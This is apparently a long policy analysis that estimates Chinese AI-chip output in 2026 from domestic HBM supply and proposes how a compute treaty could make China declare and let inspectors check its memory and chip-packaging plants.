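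Suppose CXMT makes C working stacks and, as before, one finished package in five fails. Then:

number of 950DTs = (0.75 × C + 0.1 × C) × 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.17 × C

An output of 240,000 chips implies about 1.4 million stacks from CXMT, or about 13 per wafer. That is fewer than the 18 calculated in the previous section. The difference could be due to fewer dies, worse yields or a slower start to the year.

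The result also depends on which 950DT Huawei makes. Huawei lists a 144-gigabyte version and a 96-gigabyte version, both with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI infers that the larger version has four 12-high stacks and the smaller has four 8-high ones. A 144-gigabyte chip with one dead stack would instead have 108 gigabytes and a quarter less bandwidth. CXMT is more likely to be able to make 8-high stacks in quantity, so the model assumes that every 950DT shipped in 2026 is the 96-gigabyte version. The same DRAM dies would make only 160,000 of the larger version, and fewer still given the lower yield of taller stacks.

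The last step is to convert the chips into H100e. A 950DT peaks at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 at 1,979 trillion, so one 950DT counts as 0.505 H100e and 240,000 of them count as about 121,000 H100e.

### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power in 2026. The table adds computing power to Epoch AI's breakdown by memory source. It applies the 0.505 ratio to the 950 series and assigns the rest of the 880,000 H100e to the 910C, or 0.79 H100e per chip.

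| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. The 750,000 figure is Huawei's own shipping plan, as reported in the press, and companies sometimes miss such plans. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. That gives some support to the total, but not to the split between Chinese and foreign memory, which is what matters here.

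The 910C row is the best documented, because most of the memory came from one allied company in a short time. According to Patel and colleagues, China acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls took effect. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that 80%, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the 7.6 million stacks Huawei had used by the end of 2025 to make about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, with one package in five failing. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because some of the 2025 chips used smuggled HBM, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

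The smuggling estimate is much weaker, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Two distributors of Samsung products, which allegedly sold restricted HBM to China, had sudden jumps in their published monthly revenue. Epoch AI assumes the excess came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, and again assumes Huawei received 80% of it. But Patel and colleagues believed this channel had already closed by September 2025, and prices have since risen steeply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Distributors receive less than the final buyer pays, but if their prices had risen fourfold, the same revenue would account for 20,000 950DTs with smuggled memory in 2026 instead of 80,000. The Information also said the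 full extent of the smuggling is unclear, and Samsung and SK Hynix told it that they comply with the export rules.

Sources disagree about whether the chip in the largest row, the 950PR, uses HBM. Tom's Hardware calls its memory HBM and Epoch AI doesn't, though Epoch AI allows that CXMT may have designed a hybrid of HBM and phone memory for Huawei. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) gives Huawei's name for the memory, HiBL 1.0, and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, against 4 for the HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. If a treaty defined an AI chip as a processor with HBM, the status of HiBL 1.0 would decide whether the treaty covered 379,000 H100e, and Huawei could argue either way about a memory that only it uses. Future designs will make HBM harder to define. The draft programme of a 2027 chip conference lists a Huawei paper about a memory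 made of five directly bonded wafers, which unwire.hk contrasts with the metal-filled holes of mainstream HBM. A treaty could avoid the argument by defining AI chips by their peak arithmetic rate, since the 950PR and the 950DT share a logic die.

### Adding the other Chinese designers

Epoch AI's model was built to compare Huawei with Nvidia, so it leaves out the HBM that goes to other Chinese companies. A treaty body would have to count every designer's chips. The model's shares allow a rough correction. Huawei receives 0.85 × C stacks, while China makes 1.1 × C, which is 29% more. If the other designers get as much computing power from each stack as Huawei does, China's output using domestic HBM is about 157,000 H100e, or 310,000 chips of the 950DT's class.

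This leaves the other designers enough Chinese HBM for about 70,000 such chips. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The other designers' share of CXMT's output is about 350,000 stacks, so Cambricon would miss that target even if it took all of them and put only one in each chip. To reach it, Cambricon would need foreign HBM or a different kind of memory. It may well have some foreign HBM left, because under Epoch AI's assumptions companies other than Huawei hold 2.6 million of the 13 million stockpiled stacks. But only about one in five of Cambricon's logic dies meets the specification. Cambricon will probably miss the target, so it is a poor basis for estimating national output.

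Wang and colleagues think that only Huawei, Cambricon and a few start-ups are likely to adopt CXMT's HBM, and that Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 if they could get it. The 29% correction may therefore be somewhat too large for 2026. The correction is likely to grow later, as Alibaba and others move from testing Chinese memory to buying it.

The only available correction for all memory sources together is a cruder one, which divides Huawei's total by its share of Chinese AI computing power. Epoch AI puts that share at 80%, so Huawei's 880,000 H100e implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

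### What lower yields would do to the estimate

The Reuters report in The Standard put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E at 20% to 30%. Output is proportional to yield, so the estimate of 157,000 H100e for China can be scaled to this range. If Epoch AI assumed a yield close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues model for HBM3, and the Reuters range refers to finished stacks, the result is 126,000 to 188,000 H100e. If the range refers to single dies, and 30% of the stacks are then lost in assembly, the result is 88,000 to 132,000.

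The lowest figures are less likely for two reasons. The reported yields are for a newer memory that is harder to make than the one CXMT mostly made in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate also implies fewer stacks per wafer than the 25% yield would give, so it may already include part of the correction.

Patel and colleagues, however, forecast two million stacks for 2026, which they translated into 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each. With the 950DT's four stacks and the same packaging losses as above, that supply would make 400,000 chips, or about 200,000 H100e, which is 29% above the corrected national figure. Their forecast for Huawei's total output has held up less well. They wrote that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around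 slower memory and planned to ship 750,000. Limiting HBM therefore limits the supply of good AI chips, but Huawei could get around the limit by accepting a chip that does fewer jobs well.

Memory speed is a more awkward problem for the 240,000 figure. A 950DT gets its 4 terabytes a second from four stacks, so each stack must deliver 1 terabyte a second. Ordinary HBM3 delivers about 0.8. HBM3E can reach 1.2, according to Tom's Hardware, but CXMT's version came too late for most of this year's chips, and its speed in tests was closer to HBM3's. So it isn't clear which Chinese memory could have gone into hundreds of thousands of 950DTs this year. Huawei and CXMT may have solved the problem with the custom HBM that Wang and colleagues expect from them, since a custom design can use a wider or faster connection than the industry standard. Or more of the 950DTs may contain foreign memory than Epoch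 AI assumes, in which case the domestic figure is too high.

Reports of deliveries don't establish how many chips China can make. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* says that Huawei began deploying the 950DT at scale in August 2026, ahead of its original plan, and that some recent buyers must wait until the second half of 2027. But it also cites Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, as saying that the large 950DT systems meant for training were still being tested, with volume supply due at the end of the year or early in 2027. Huawei may have finished many chips that it has not yet installed, and the year-long wait could reflect either strong demand or weak supply.

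Huawei's plans for 2027 suggest that it doesn't expect to have enough Chinese HBM. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This too comes from The Information's anonymous sources. Such a plan seems hard to reconcile with Chinese HBM supply growing as fast as the wafer forecasts, although Huawei might also prefer foreign memory for its quality. On balance, the 157,000 figure seems more likely to be too high than too low, and 90,000 to 160,000 H100e seems a fair range for chips with Chinese HBM in 2026.

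### Other published estimates

Earlier estimates of Chinese output are mostly lower than Epoch AI's. None of them separates chips with Chinese memory from chips with foreign memory, so they can be used to check the total of 880,000 H100e but not the 121,000 H100e with Chinese memory.

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes one million Huawei chips in 2026 in its median case and two million in its high case, split equally between the 910C and the 950 series. At the conversion rates used above, these come to about 650,000 and 1.3 million H100e. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, gives an estimate equivalent to 390,000 Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100. CNAS got this figure by averaging a SemiAnalysis estimate of 300,000 chips with a Bloomberg estimate of 700,000. It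 treated the SemiAnalysis figure as the limit for all of China because it assumed HBM was the bottleneck.

The Institute for Progress gives the lowest figures, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. Feith (2026) cited them to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream*. Epoch AI counts one B300 as 6.75 Ascend 950s in 4-bit arithmetic, and at that rate the range is roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100e.

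Most of the gap between these figures and Epoch AI's could come from the 950PR. An analyst who assumed that every Ascend needs HBM would have left out its 379,000 H100e, and without them Epoch AI's total would be about 500,000. McGuire, CNAS and Feith also argue for keeping strict export controls, and a low estimate of Chinese production supports that argument. McGuire does allow for this by including a high case that doubles his assumptions.

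### 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. It assumes that Huawei will get only 65% of CXMT's stacks by then, because more designers will be competing for them. Adjusting the estimate to cover all of China therefore requires a larger correction than in 2026, and would give nearly 1.5 million H100e.

The growth comes mainly from more HBM wafers. If CXMT increases its HBM production evenly between the year-end forecasts, it will start about 730,000 HBM wafers in the twelve months that supply the chips of 2028, 6.6 times as many as for 2026. Huawei's share of these wafers shrinks, so its supply grows by a factor of about 5.8. Epoch AI's estimate rises by a factor of eight, so the rest must come from better yields or more computing power per stack. Without either, Huawei would make about 700,000 H100e in 2028. The estimate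 also relies on the guess by Wang and colleagues that the government will push CXMT into HBM, and it assumes that packaging keeps up, which is doubtful for 2028 (see the previous section).

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Nvidia's output will be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028, but at the extremes of its confidence intervals the ratio could be just over 20. Huawei's output could therefore be several times the median, or Nvidia's much lower.

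Epoch AI offers an optimistic scenario for 2030, which it warns is far rougher than its other estimates. Chinese firms would be starting 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in the year. HBM wafer starts would be 18 times as high as at the end of 2026. Much lower wafer starts in the preceding months held down 2026's output, which accounts for another factor of about three. Epoch AI also assumes that the 2030 chip, the Ascend 980, will have eight times the arithmetic rate of the 950 and four times the memory of the 96-gigabyte 950DT, so each gigabyte supports twice as much computing. Together, these three factors multiply 2026's output by roughly 120, to about 14 million H100e.

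Any of these inputs could be wrong. Huawei has published no specifications for the Ascend 980. Epoch AI mentions other estimates that put Chinese DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month in 2030, which would lower the range to between 8 and 13 million H100e. Chips that do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory also need more logic silicon, so SMIC's wafer supply might limit production before memory does. Even so, a treaty negotiated in 2027 would have to last into a period when unmonitored Chinese production could plausibly be ten or even a hundred times what it is today.

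### Small beside Nvidia, large beside the treaty's limit

Huawei's 121,000 H100e with Chinese HBM is about 0.5% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. The national total of 157,000 is under 0.7%. It is reasonable to treat these amounts as negligible when assessing whether China can compete with the United States in AI hardware.

The judgement is very different under a treaty that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of its peak 16-bit rate, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so reaching 10^24 takes about 29,000 H100-days. The table shows how long different parts of Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would take to reach that threshold.

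| Computing power | Share of the 121,000 H100e | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e (the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster) | 0.013% | 5 years |
| 1,210 H100e | 1% | 24 days |
| 12,100 H100e | 10% | 2.4 days |
| 121,000 H100e | 100% | 6 hours |

One percent of a year's output, about 2,400 chips, would be enough to break the treaty's main rule every month. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which would shorten the time by a factor of 2.5, to about ten days.

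Huawei's chips would probably take longer than the table suggests. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, while its data sheet suggests 79%. If the 950DT fell short by the same proportion, 24 days would become 32. Software is a bigger obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. That attempt predates the 950DT, and 聯合新聞網 reports that the new chip slightly outperforms the H200 at running models, although running a model is easier than training one. Even at a quarter of the assumed utilization, the 1% would finish in about three months, and a government that wanted to break the rule could wait that long.

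*Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that a data centre built on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips opened in China in November to serve foreign customers. It cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of around $20,000 per chip, it can hold at most 7,500 of them, or 3,800 H100e. If half the money went on buildings, power and networking, this data centre, which is small by industry standards, would still pass 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

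The two comparisons differ so much because Nvidia's output grows every year while the treaty's limit stays fixed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make almost 100 million H100e in 2028. Huawei's output on Chinese HBM could grow eightfold by then and still be only about 1% of Nvidia's, but it would support eight times as many prohibited training runs. Nvidia's chips would also be less of a counterweight under a treaty, because they would be in declared data centres. If the holder of 1,210 unmonitored H100e trained above the limit, it would be competing with companies that were forbidden to do so, however many chips they owned.

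Uncertainty about CXMT's yields alone accounts for the gap of about 100,000 H100e between the lowest and highest figures above. That gap is some 80 times the amount needed to complete a prohibited run within a month. Better estimates of yield would not narrow it nearly enough, but the companies' own production records could.

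## What would China have to declare?

China would have to declare every plant that makes HBM or assembles AI chips, the wafers, dies and stacks that pass through each plant, and everything in stock on the day the treaty begins. No published proposal contains such a list. Several call for a treaty body to monitor chip production but don't specify what memory or packaging plants would have to report.

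A declaration is a state's formal report to a treaty body on its sites, capacity, output and stocks. The body would need one from China more than from South Korea, because outsiders have few other figures on Chinese production. Governments can trace imported chips through customs records, but a country can evade that check by making its chips at home, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

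### What existing proposals ask of producers

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the broadest scope, because it extends to memory and packaging plants. But the draft leaves the definition of a production facility and the methods for monitoring one to an annex that nobody has written.

Read literally, the draft would also let CXMT send HBM stacks to any packaging house in China without telling anyone, even though the treaty body would monitor how it made them. The draft defines an AI chip as a circuit designed primarily for AI computations, and an HBM stack only stores data. A stack would therefore count as an ordinary "advanced computer chip", a category that covers anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Article VI doesn't restrict transfers of such chips within a member country. The annex could fix this by listing HBM stacks as "relevant hardware", a term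 that Article VI uses but does not define.

Article V, which deals with existing chips, is a better model for a declaration. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clustered AI chips, listing their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. These rules could also cover HBM stacks, but the reports would have to be more frequent. If Chinese packaging houses received 960,000 stacks a year, about 240,000 would arrive in the 90 days between updates, enough for 60,000 Ascend 950DTs.

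Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of production facilities covering the key parts of the supply chain. Firms would also keep chain-of-custody records of every component they transferred or stored. Such records would suit HBM well, since a stack usually passes from one company to another before it becomes part of a chip. Their proposed inspections, however, are for fabs, the plants that make silicon dies, where inspectors would check claimed capacity and audit inventory. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

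*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches the most detailed accounting scheme. States would declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, with locations, specifications and identifiers. Baker works through the ways a state might cheat, such as under-reporting a fab's output, hiding extra machines inside a declared fab or building a secret fab. He offers the scheme as an illustration, not as a policy recommendation. It too is built around fabs, and it has no separate accounts for memory or packaging.

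Baker also explains that a declaration is useful even from a state that may lie, because a false report commits the state to details that are easier to disprove than a general denial. Syria, for example, told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. According to the shipping documents, the barite was for filtering acid. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that inspectors later concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

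### Plants, machines and wafers

The declaration should begin with a list of sites, their owners and the work done at each. The list need not be public. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement, according to Scher and colleagues.

Even this simple list would settle whether XMC makes any HBM and who makes the memory that Huawei sells under its own name. If China declared that XMC made none, a single XMC HBM stack found at a packaging house would prove the declaration false. The declaration also has to define its units, because the 30,000 "units" a month at CXMT's Shanghai packaging plant could be wafers or stacks.

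The plant should list the machines that etch vias, thin wafers and bond dies on each line that can make HBM, because these machines limit how much it can make. If a plant declared enough bonders for 500,000 stacks a year and packaging houses received 700,000 from it, inspectors would know that it had left some machines out. Allied companies could help check this list, because most of China's stacking tools came from abroad and the toolmakers know how many they sold. This check will get weaker as Chinese toolmakers replace foreign ones.

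China would have to declare wafer starts for all DRAM, including ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will reach 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. If CXMT recorded 1% of those wafers as ordinary memory but processed them as HBM, it would gain 42,000 HBM wafers a year, or about 750,000 stacks at 18 per wafer. That is more than three-quarters of the 960,000 stacks in Huawei's expected 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM. A declaration limited to HBM lines would miss all the diverted wafers. If the declaration covered the whole plant, CXMT would have to invent buyers for ordinary memory that it had never made.

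Inspectors could compare the wafer figures with the plant's purchases of blank wafers. Scher and Thiergart question whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Blank wafers aren't specific to AI, but this matters less when the plant has to account for every wafer, whatever it became. Inspectors could also compare the plant's electricity use with its declared wafer starts, though this would be a rougher check. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have similarly used gaps between China's energy consumption and its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were too high.

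### Dies, stacks and scrap

For each batch of wafers, CXMT should declare how many dies passed its tests. Tongfu and any other firm that stacks dies for CXMT would declare how many they received. If CXMT understated its pass rate, Tongfu's records could show more good dies than CXMT claimed to have made. The two companies would have to falsify their records together to hide the mismatch.

Each finished stack needs a serial number, recorded with its type, height, date and buyer. A packaging house that had diverted a stack could not replace it with one from a later delivery. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers won't stop a determined adversary. For instance, a plant could put the same number on two stacks, and inspectors would notice only if they saw both.

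A company could hide good parts by claiming that they failed and were scrapped. Scher and colleagues would count broken finished chips as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction, and would forbid owners to salvage parts without permission. Stacks and packages need the same rules, since a failed package can still be useful. A 950DT with one dead stack out of four keeps its full arithmetic rate and three quarters of its memory. If the declaration listed failed stacks and packages by serial number, inspectors could catch a company that reported a part as scrap and later used it.

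### What packaging houses would report

A packaging firm would declare the HBM stacks it received, the packages it started, the packages that failed and the chips it shipped. For each chip, it would list the serial numbers of the stacks inside. Inspectors could then catch a firm that claimed to have used stacks it had passed to someone else.

The 950PR probably has no HBM, so a packaging house that reported only HBM packages could truthfully leave all 750,000 of these chips out of its declaration. It should therefore also report every logic die above an agreed arithmetic rate. The count would then be right even if the firm labelled a 950DT as a 950PR.

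Packaging houses also need to report quickly. Baker describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "mailbox declarations" for a similar flow of material. The operator of a nuclear plant declares certain materials when it receives them and then holds them for a set time, during which inspectors may arrive at short notice. If a packaging house had to record each delivery on arrival, it couldn't wait to see whether inspectors were coming before deciding what to write.

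### Opening stocks and new plants

The treaty body also needs to know what China already has. A mistake in this opening inventory could go unnoticed for years. If China left out 100,000 HBM stacks, it could later put them into 25,000 950DTs, or about 12,600 H100e, and each year's accounts would still add up.

Article V's register would cover a warehouse of unsold Ascends, because Scher and colleagues count chips stored together as a cluster even if they are not connected, but it would not cover a crate of HBM in the same warehouse. The opening declaration should therefore list loose HBM stacks by maker, type and serial number, including any foreign stacks left from before the 2024 controls. Inspectors could use allied sales records to find how many stacks were sold to China, subtract those in declared chips and ask China to account for the rest. Smuggled stacks would be harder to find, since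 the records list another buyer. Inspectors would have no outside figure for Chinese stacks made before the treaty.

Unfinished goods could be an even larger omission. CXMT is forecast to be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, and a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. At that rate, about 150,000 wafers' worth of memory would be in production when the treaty began, or 2.7 million stacks at 18 per wafer. The true figure is probably lower, because CXMT seems to be behind the forecast, but a list of only finished stacks would leave out most of the HBM China was about to have.

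China should also declare planned expansions, such as CXMT's new DRAM plants and the packaging lines due in 2028 and 2029. According to Baker, the IAEA requires states to report the design of their nuclear facilities and checks it during and after construction. Similar reports for chip plants would let inspectors catch a company that installed more tools than it had announced. They would also give the treaty body a baseline if it wanted to limit output. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production quotas among their regulatory tools, and Scher and colleagues would allow annual caps so that no country could build up enough capacity to leave the treaty and race ahead.

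### What an uncertain yield can hide

Inspectors would check these figures against each other with a material balance:

opening stock + production = shipments + scrap + closing stock

If the left side is larger, some stacks are unaccounted for. This check works well once every stack has a recorded serial number. Its weak point is production, because a stack the plant never recorded appears nowhere in the equation. Inspectors can only estimate how many stacks the plant should have made, based on its yield and the number of wafers it started.

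Take the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs again. At four stacks each, they contain 960,000 good stacks. At an overall yield of 25%, the plant must have started enough wafers for 3.84 million stacks if nothing had failed. But suppose inspectors know only that the yield is between 20% and 30%, the range that Reuters' sources gave for CXMT's HBM3E. The same wafers could then have produced any of the following:

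| Overall yield | Good stacks | Ascend 950DTs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 768,000 | 192,000 | 97,000 |
| 25% | 960,000 | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 30% | 1,152,000 | 288,000 | 145,000 |

If the plant declared a yield of 25% but achieved 30%, it could hide 192,000 stacks without contradicting anything the inspectors knew. That is enough for 48,000 chips, or about 24,000 H100e. If it declared 20%, it could hide twice as many. The table leaves out packages that fail during assembly. If one in five failed, the plant would need 25% more stacks to make the same 240,000 chips, and declaring a yield of 25% instead of 30% would still hide 48,000 finished chips.

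The draft treaty's cluster limit of 16 H100e is about 32 of these chips, or 128 stacks, so the hidden stacks would be enough for 1,500 clusters of that size. Scher and colleagues also set a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which is stricter for Huawei's chips because fourteen 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each would exceed it with only 56 stacks. To detect the loss of even 128 stacks using wafer starts alone, inspectors would need to know the yield to within about 0.003 percentage points, which is more exact than any figure a chip plant could give them.

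The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, rather than account for every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for one weapon, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Baker reports that critics say a weapon could take much less, perhaps between an eighth and a half as much. A compute treaty could set a similar goal for HBM, such as detecting the loss of 9,600 stacks. That is enough for about 1,200 H100e, which could complete a prohibited training run in 24 days. Because 9,600 stacks is 1% of the annual output in the example, inspectors would need to know the yield to within a quarter of a percentage point. An uncertainty of five points would be 20 times too large.

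More detailed declarations would reduce the uncertainty. To hide a true yield of 30% behind the modelled 25%, a company would have to claim that 35% of its dies passed when about 43% did, or that 70% of its stacks worked when about 86% did. If it reported both rates for every batch, it would have to invent thousands of consistent figures instead of one yearly average. Yields also change as engineers learn, so last year's yield is only a rough guide to this year's. The draft treaty would restrict research that improves the fabrication of chip components. That might keep yields steadier, but it would also give a plant a reason to hide any improvement.

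### Matching memory records with packaging records

Packaging records help most when the packaging house is the one cheating. Without the memory maker's declaration, a packaging house could report fewer chips than it made. Once the memory maker has declared how many stacks it shipped there, the packaging house has to account for each one. It could still claim that good packages had failed. If it started 300,000 packages and 20% failed, but it reported 25%, it would have 15,000 chips to hide, or about 7,600 H100e. However, the packages it reported as failed should still exist as scrap, and if the treaty body counts them as working until it has certified their destruction, the packaging house has to present them.

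Matching the two sets of records works less well if the memory plant is cheating, because unrecorded stacks would be missing from both. Packaging those stacks into the 48,000 hidden chips in the example would still take 96,000 logic dies, so a declaration of logic dies from SMIC would give inspectors another chance to find the chips. But Huawei seems to have so many more logic dies than its HBM supply can use that 96,000 would be easy to miss unless the opening inventory had also counted logic dies.

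Matching records from two Chinese companies are also weaker evidence than matching records from Samsung and TSMC, which answer to different governments. CXMT, Tongfu and SMIC all answer to the government that would sign the declaration, which could tell them what to write. To falsify their records, they would have to agree on dates, batches and serial numbers, and every extra record would give them another chance to make a mistake. But if they did this carefully, inspectors who saw only the paperwork would find nothing wrong.

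Paperwork also doesn't help inspectors find an undeclared plant. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons using secret facilities instead. The IAEA's original agreements covered only declared nuclear sites and left out uranium mines and mills. After the Iraqi case, states negotiated additional protocols that require information on mines, mills and centrifuge manufacturing.

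A DRAM plant would be very hard to hide, but China wouldn't need a secret one if CXMT could take unrecorded HBM stacks from a declared plant. China would then need only a place to package them. At 25 interposers per wafer, 48,000 chips a year would take about 160 interposer wafers a month, or 1% of the multi-chip packaging capacity that SJ Semiconductor alone is planning.

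## How would inspectors check memory and packaging plants?

Inspectors could count HBM at four points on its way from blank wafer to finished AI chip and compare each count with the plants' declarations. If China gave them access to only one point, the best choice would be the final test at the plants that stack HBM. Stacks normally pass through this test before anyone stores them or ships them to a declared or undeclared packaging site. Counting HBM would still miss the Ascend 950PR, which probably contains no HBM and makes up half of Huawei's output in 2026.

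No arms control treaty covers chip plants, so inspectors would have to borrow procedures from other fields. The IAEA checks civilian nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks chemical plants. Baker adapts the IAEA's methods to chip fabs in an appendix. Most of these methods would also work in stacking and packaging plants, but some would fail because an HBM stack is so small.

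### Four places to count

| Point | What inspectors count | What they compare it with | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers entering the HBM line | Wafers | Blank wafers bought and all DRAM wafers started | Stacks hidden behind an understated yield |
| Stacks leaving final test | Working and failed stacks | Stacks begun on the bonding machines | Dies stacked at another site; chips without HBM |
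| Stacks entering the packaging house | Serial numbers of stacks | The memory plant's shipments | Stacks that went elsewhere |
| Finished chips leaving the packaging house | Chips and the stacks inside them | Stacks and logic dies received | Chips packaged elsewhere |

Inspectors can't tell an HBM wafer from any other DRAM wafer until a machine has etched the vias. Packaging houses such as Tongfu and JCET may do some of this etching for CXMT, in which case inspectors would have to count the wafers when they arrive there. Wafers are easy to count because they usually travel in carriers of 25. The roughly 110,000 HBM wafers needed for the chips of 2026 would fill about 4,400 carriers.

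But a plant that understated its yield by five percentage points could still hide enough stacks for 48,000 chips, based on the calculation in the previous section. Nuclear inspectors have some idea of how much plutonium a batch of reactor waste should contain, whereas a chip plant's yield changes from month to month.

Counting at final test avoids the problem. Every stack starts on a bonding machine and ends at a tester, which passes or fails it:

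stacks begun = stacks passed + stacks failed + stacks still in process

An automatic counter on each bonding machine would supply the left side. Baker suggests such instruments for chip-making machines or their power supplies. The items on the right are physical objects, including the failures, that the plant has to present on request, so inspectors wouldn't need to estimate the stacking yield.

### If inspectors had access to only one point

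Suppose Chinese plants finish 80,000 working stacks a month and put 8,000 of them in a warehouse. Inspectors at the packaging houses would see 72,000 stacks arrive and the right number of chips leave, so all the records would match. After a year, the warehouse would hold 96,000 stacks, enough for 24,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 12,000 H100e. Inspectors at final test would have counted all 80,000 stacks each month and could ask to see the 8,000 that didn't reach the packaging houses.

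Inspectors at the packaging houses would also miss chips packaged at an undeclared site, which could be very small. The previous section suggested a detection goal of 9,600 stacks, enough for 2,400 chips. At 25 interposers per wafer, those chips would need 96 interposer wafers, or eight a month for a year. A count at final test would show that 9,600 stacks had left the memory plant and never reached a declared packaging house, though it would not locate the undeclared site.

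CXMT could get around this count by sending good dies to a secret stacking plant. Secret stacking would be harder than secret packaging, because it isn't clear that Chinese firms can stack HBM in quantity even openly. Inspectors could guard against it by also counting the HBM wafers that leave CXMT.

The 950PR leaves a bigger gap, because CXMT makes so much phone-type memory that counting it would help little. The logic die is scarcer, so if China allowed a second inspection point, counting the logic dies that leave SMIC would add more than any of the other three points in the table.

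### The baseline visit

The first inspection would check that the plant matches its declared design. For nuclear plants, according to Baker, IAEA inspectors look around, measure rooms with simple tools and study satellite images. Sometimes they use equipment that can detect changes to a room or nearby underground rooms. In a chip plant, inspectors could also trace the gas, vacuum and cooling lines that etching machines need, and ask about any that disappear into a wall.

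Inspectors would then list and tag the machines. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output. That estimate would be far too high for HBM, because CXMT uses the same lithography machines for ordinary memory, which accounts for 90% or more of its wafers. Counting bonding machines and stack testers would give a tighter limit, though some of them may also be used for stacked memory that goes into ordinary servers.

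The opening inventory is the most disruptive part. At a large nuclear plant, it can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, and Baker notes that it tends to involve a shutdown. CXMT would be unlikely to agree to a shutdown. Its revenue in 2025 was about $8.6 billion, so stopping for seven days would cost it about $165 million in sales, more than the IAEA's entire verification budget of roughly $150 million in 2022.

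Inspectors would have to take inventory while the plant was running. They could choose a moment for CXMT to save a copy of the production software's records, then immediately check whether randomly selected carriers and trays were in their recorded locations.

### Counters, cameras and seals

The IAEA reduces the need to recount nuclear material by putting it in tamper-indicating containers, under cameras, or both. If nobody has opened the container, the last count is still correct. The agency checks about 25,000 seals a year, and each has a unique identifier so that a plant can't swap in a copy. In a stacking plant, inspectors would seal trays of finished stacks, bins of rejects and any bonding machine declared idle. Cameras would watch the testers, the scrap bins and the storeroom door.

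A plant might also tamper with the instruments. The three defences Baker describes are seals on the cameras, authentication of their data, and tests with calibration materials. For a stack tester, inspectors could bring reference stacks, some good and some dead. A tester rigged to reject good stacks would also reject the good reference stacks, unless the plant could recognise them.

Monitoring the gates would work much less well. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at three missile assembly plants. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few monitored exits, and 30 monitors lived nearby to check it, with an X-ray scanner if necessary. Baker lists the same arrangement as a possible measure for chip fabs.

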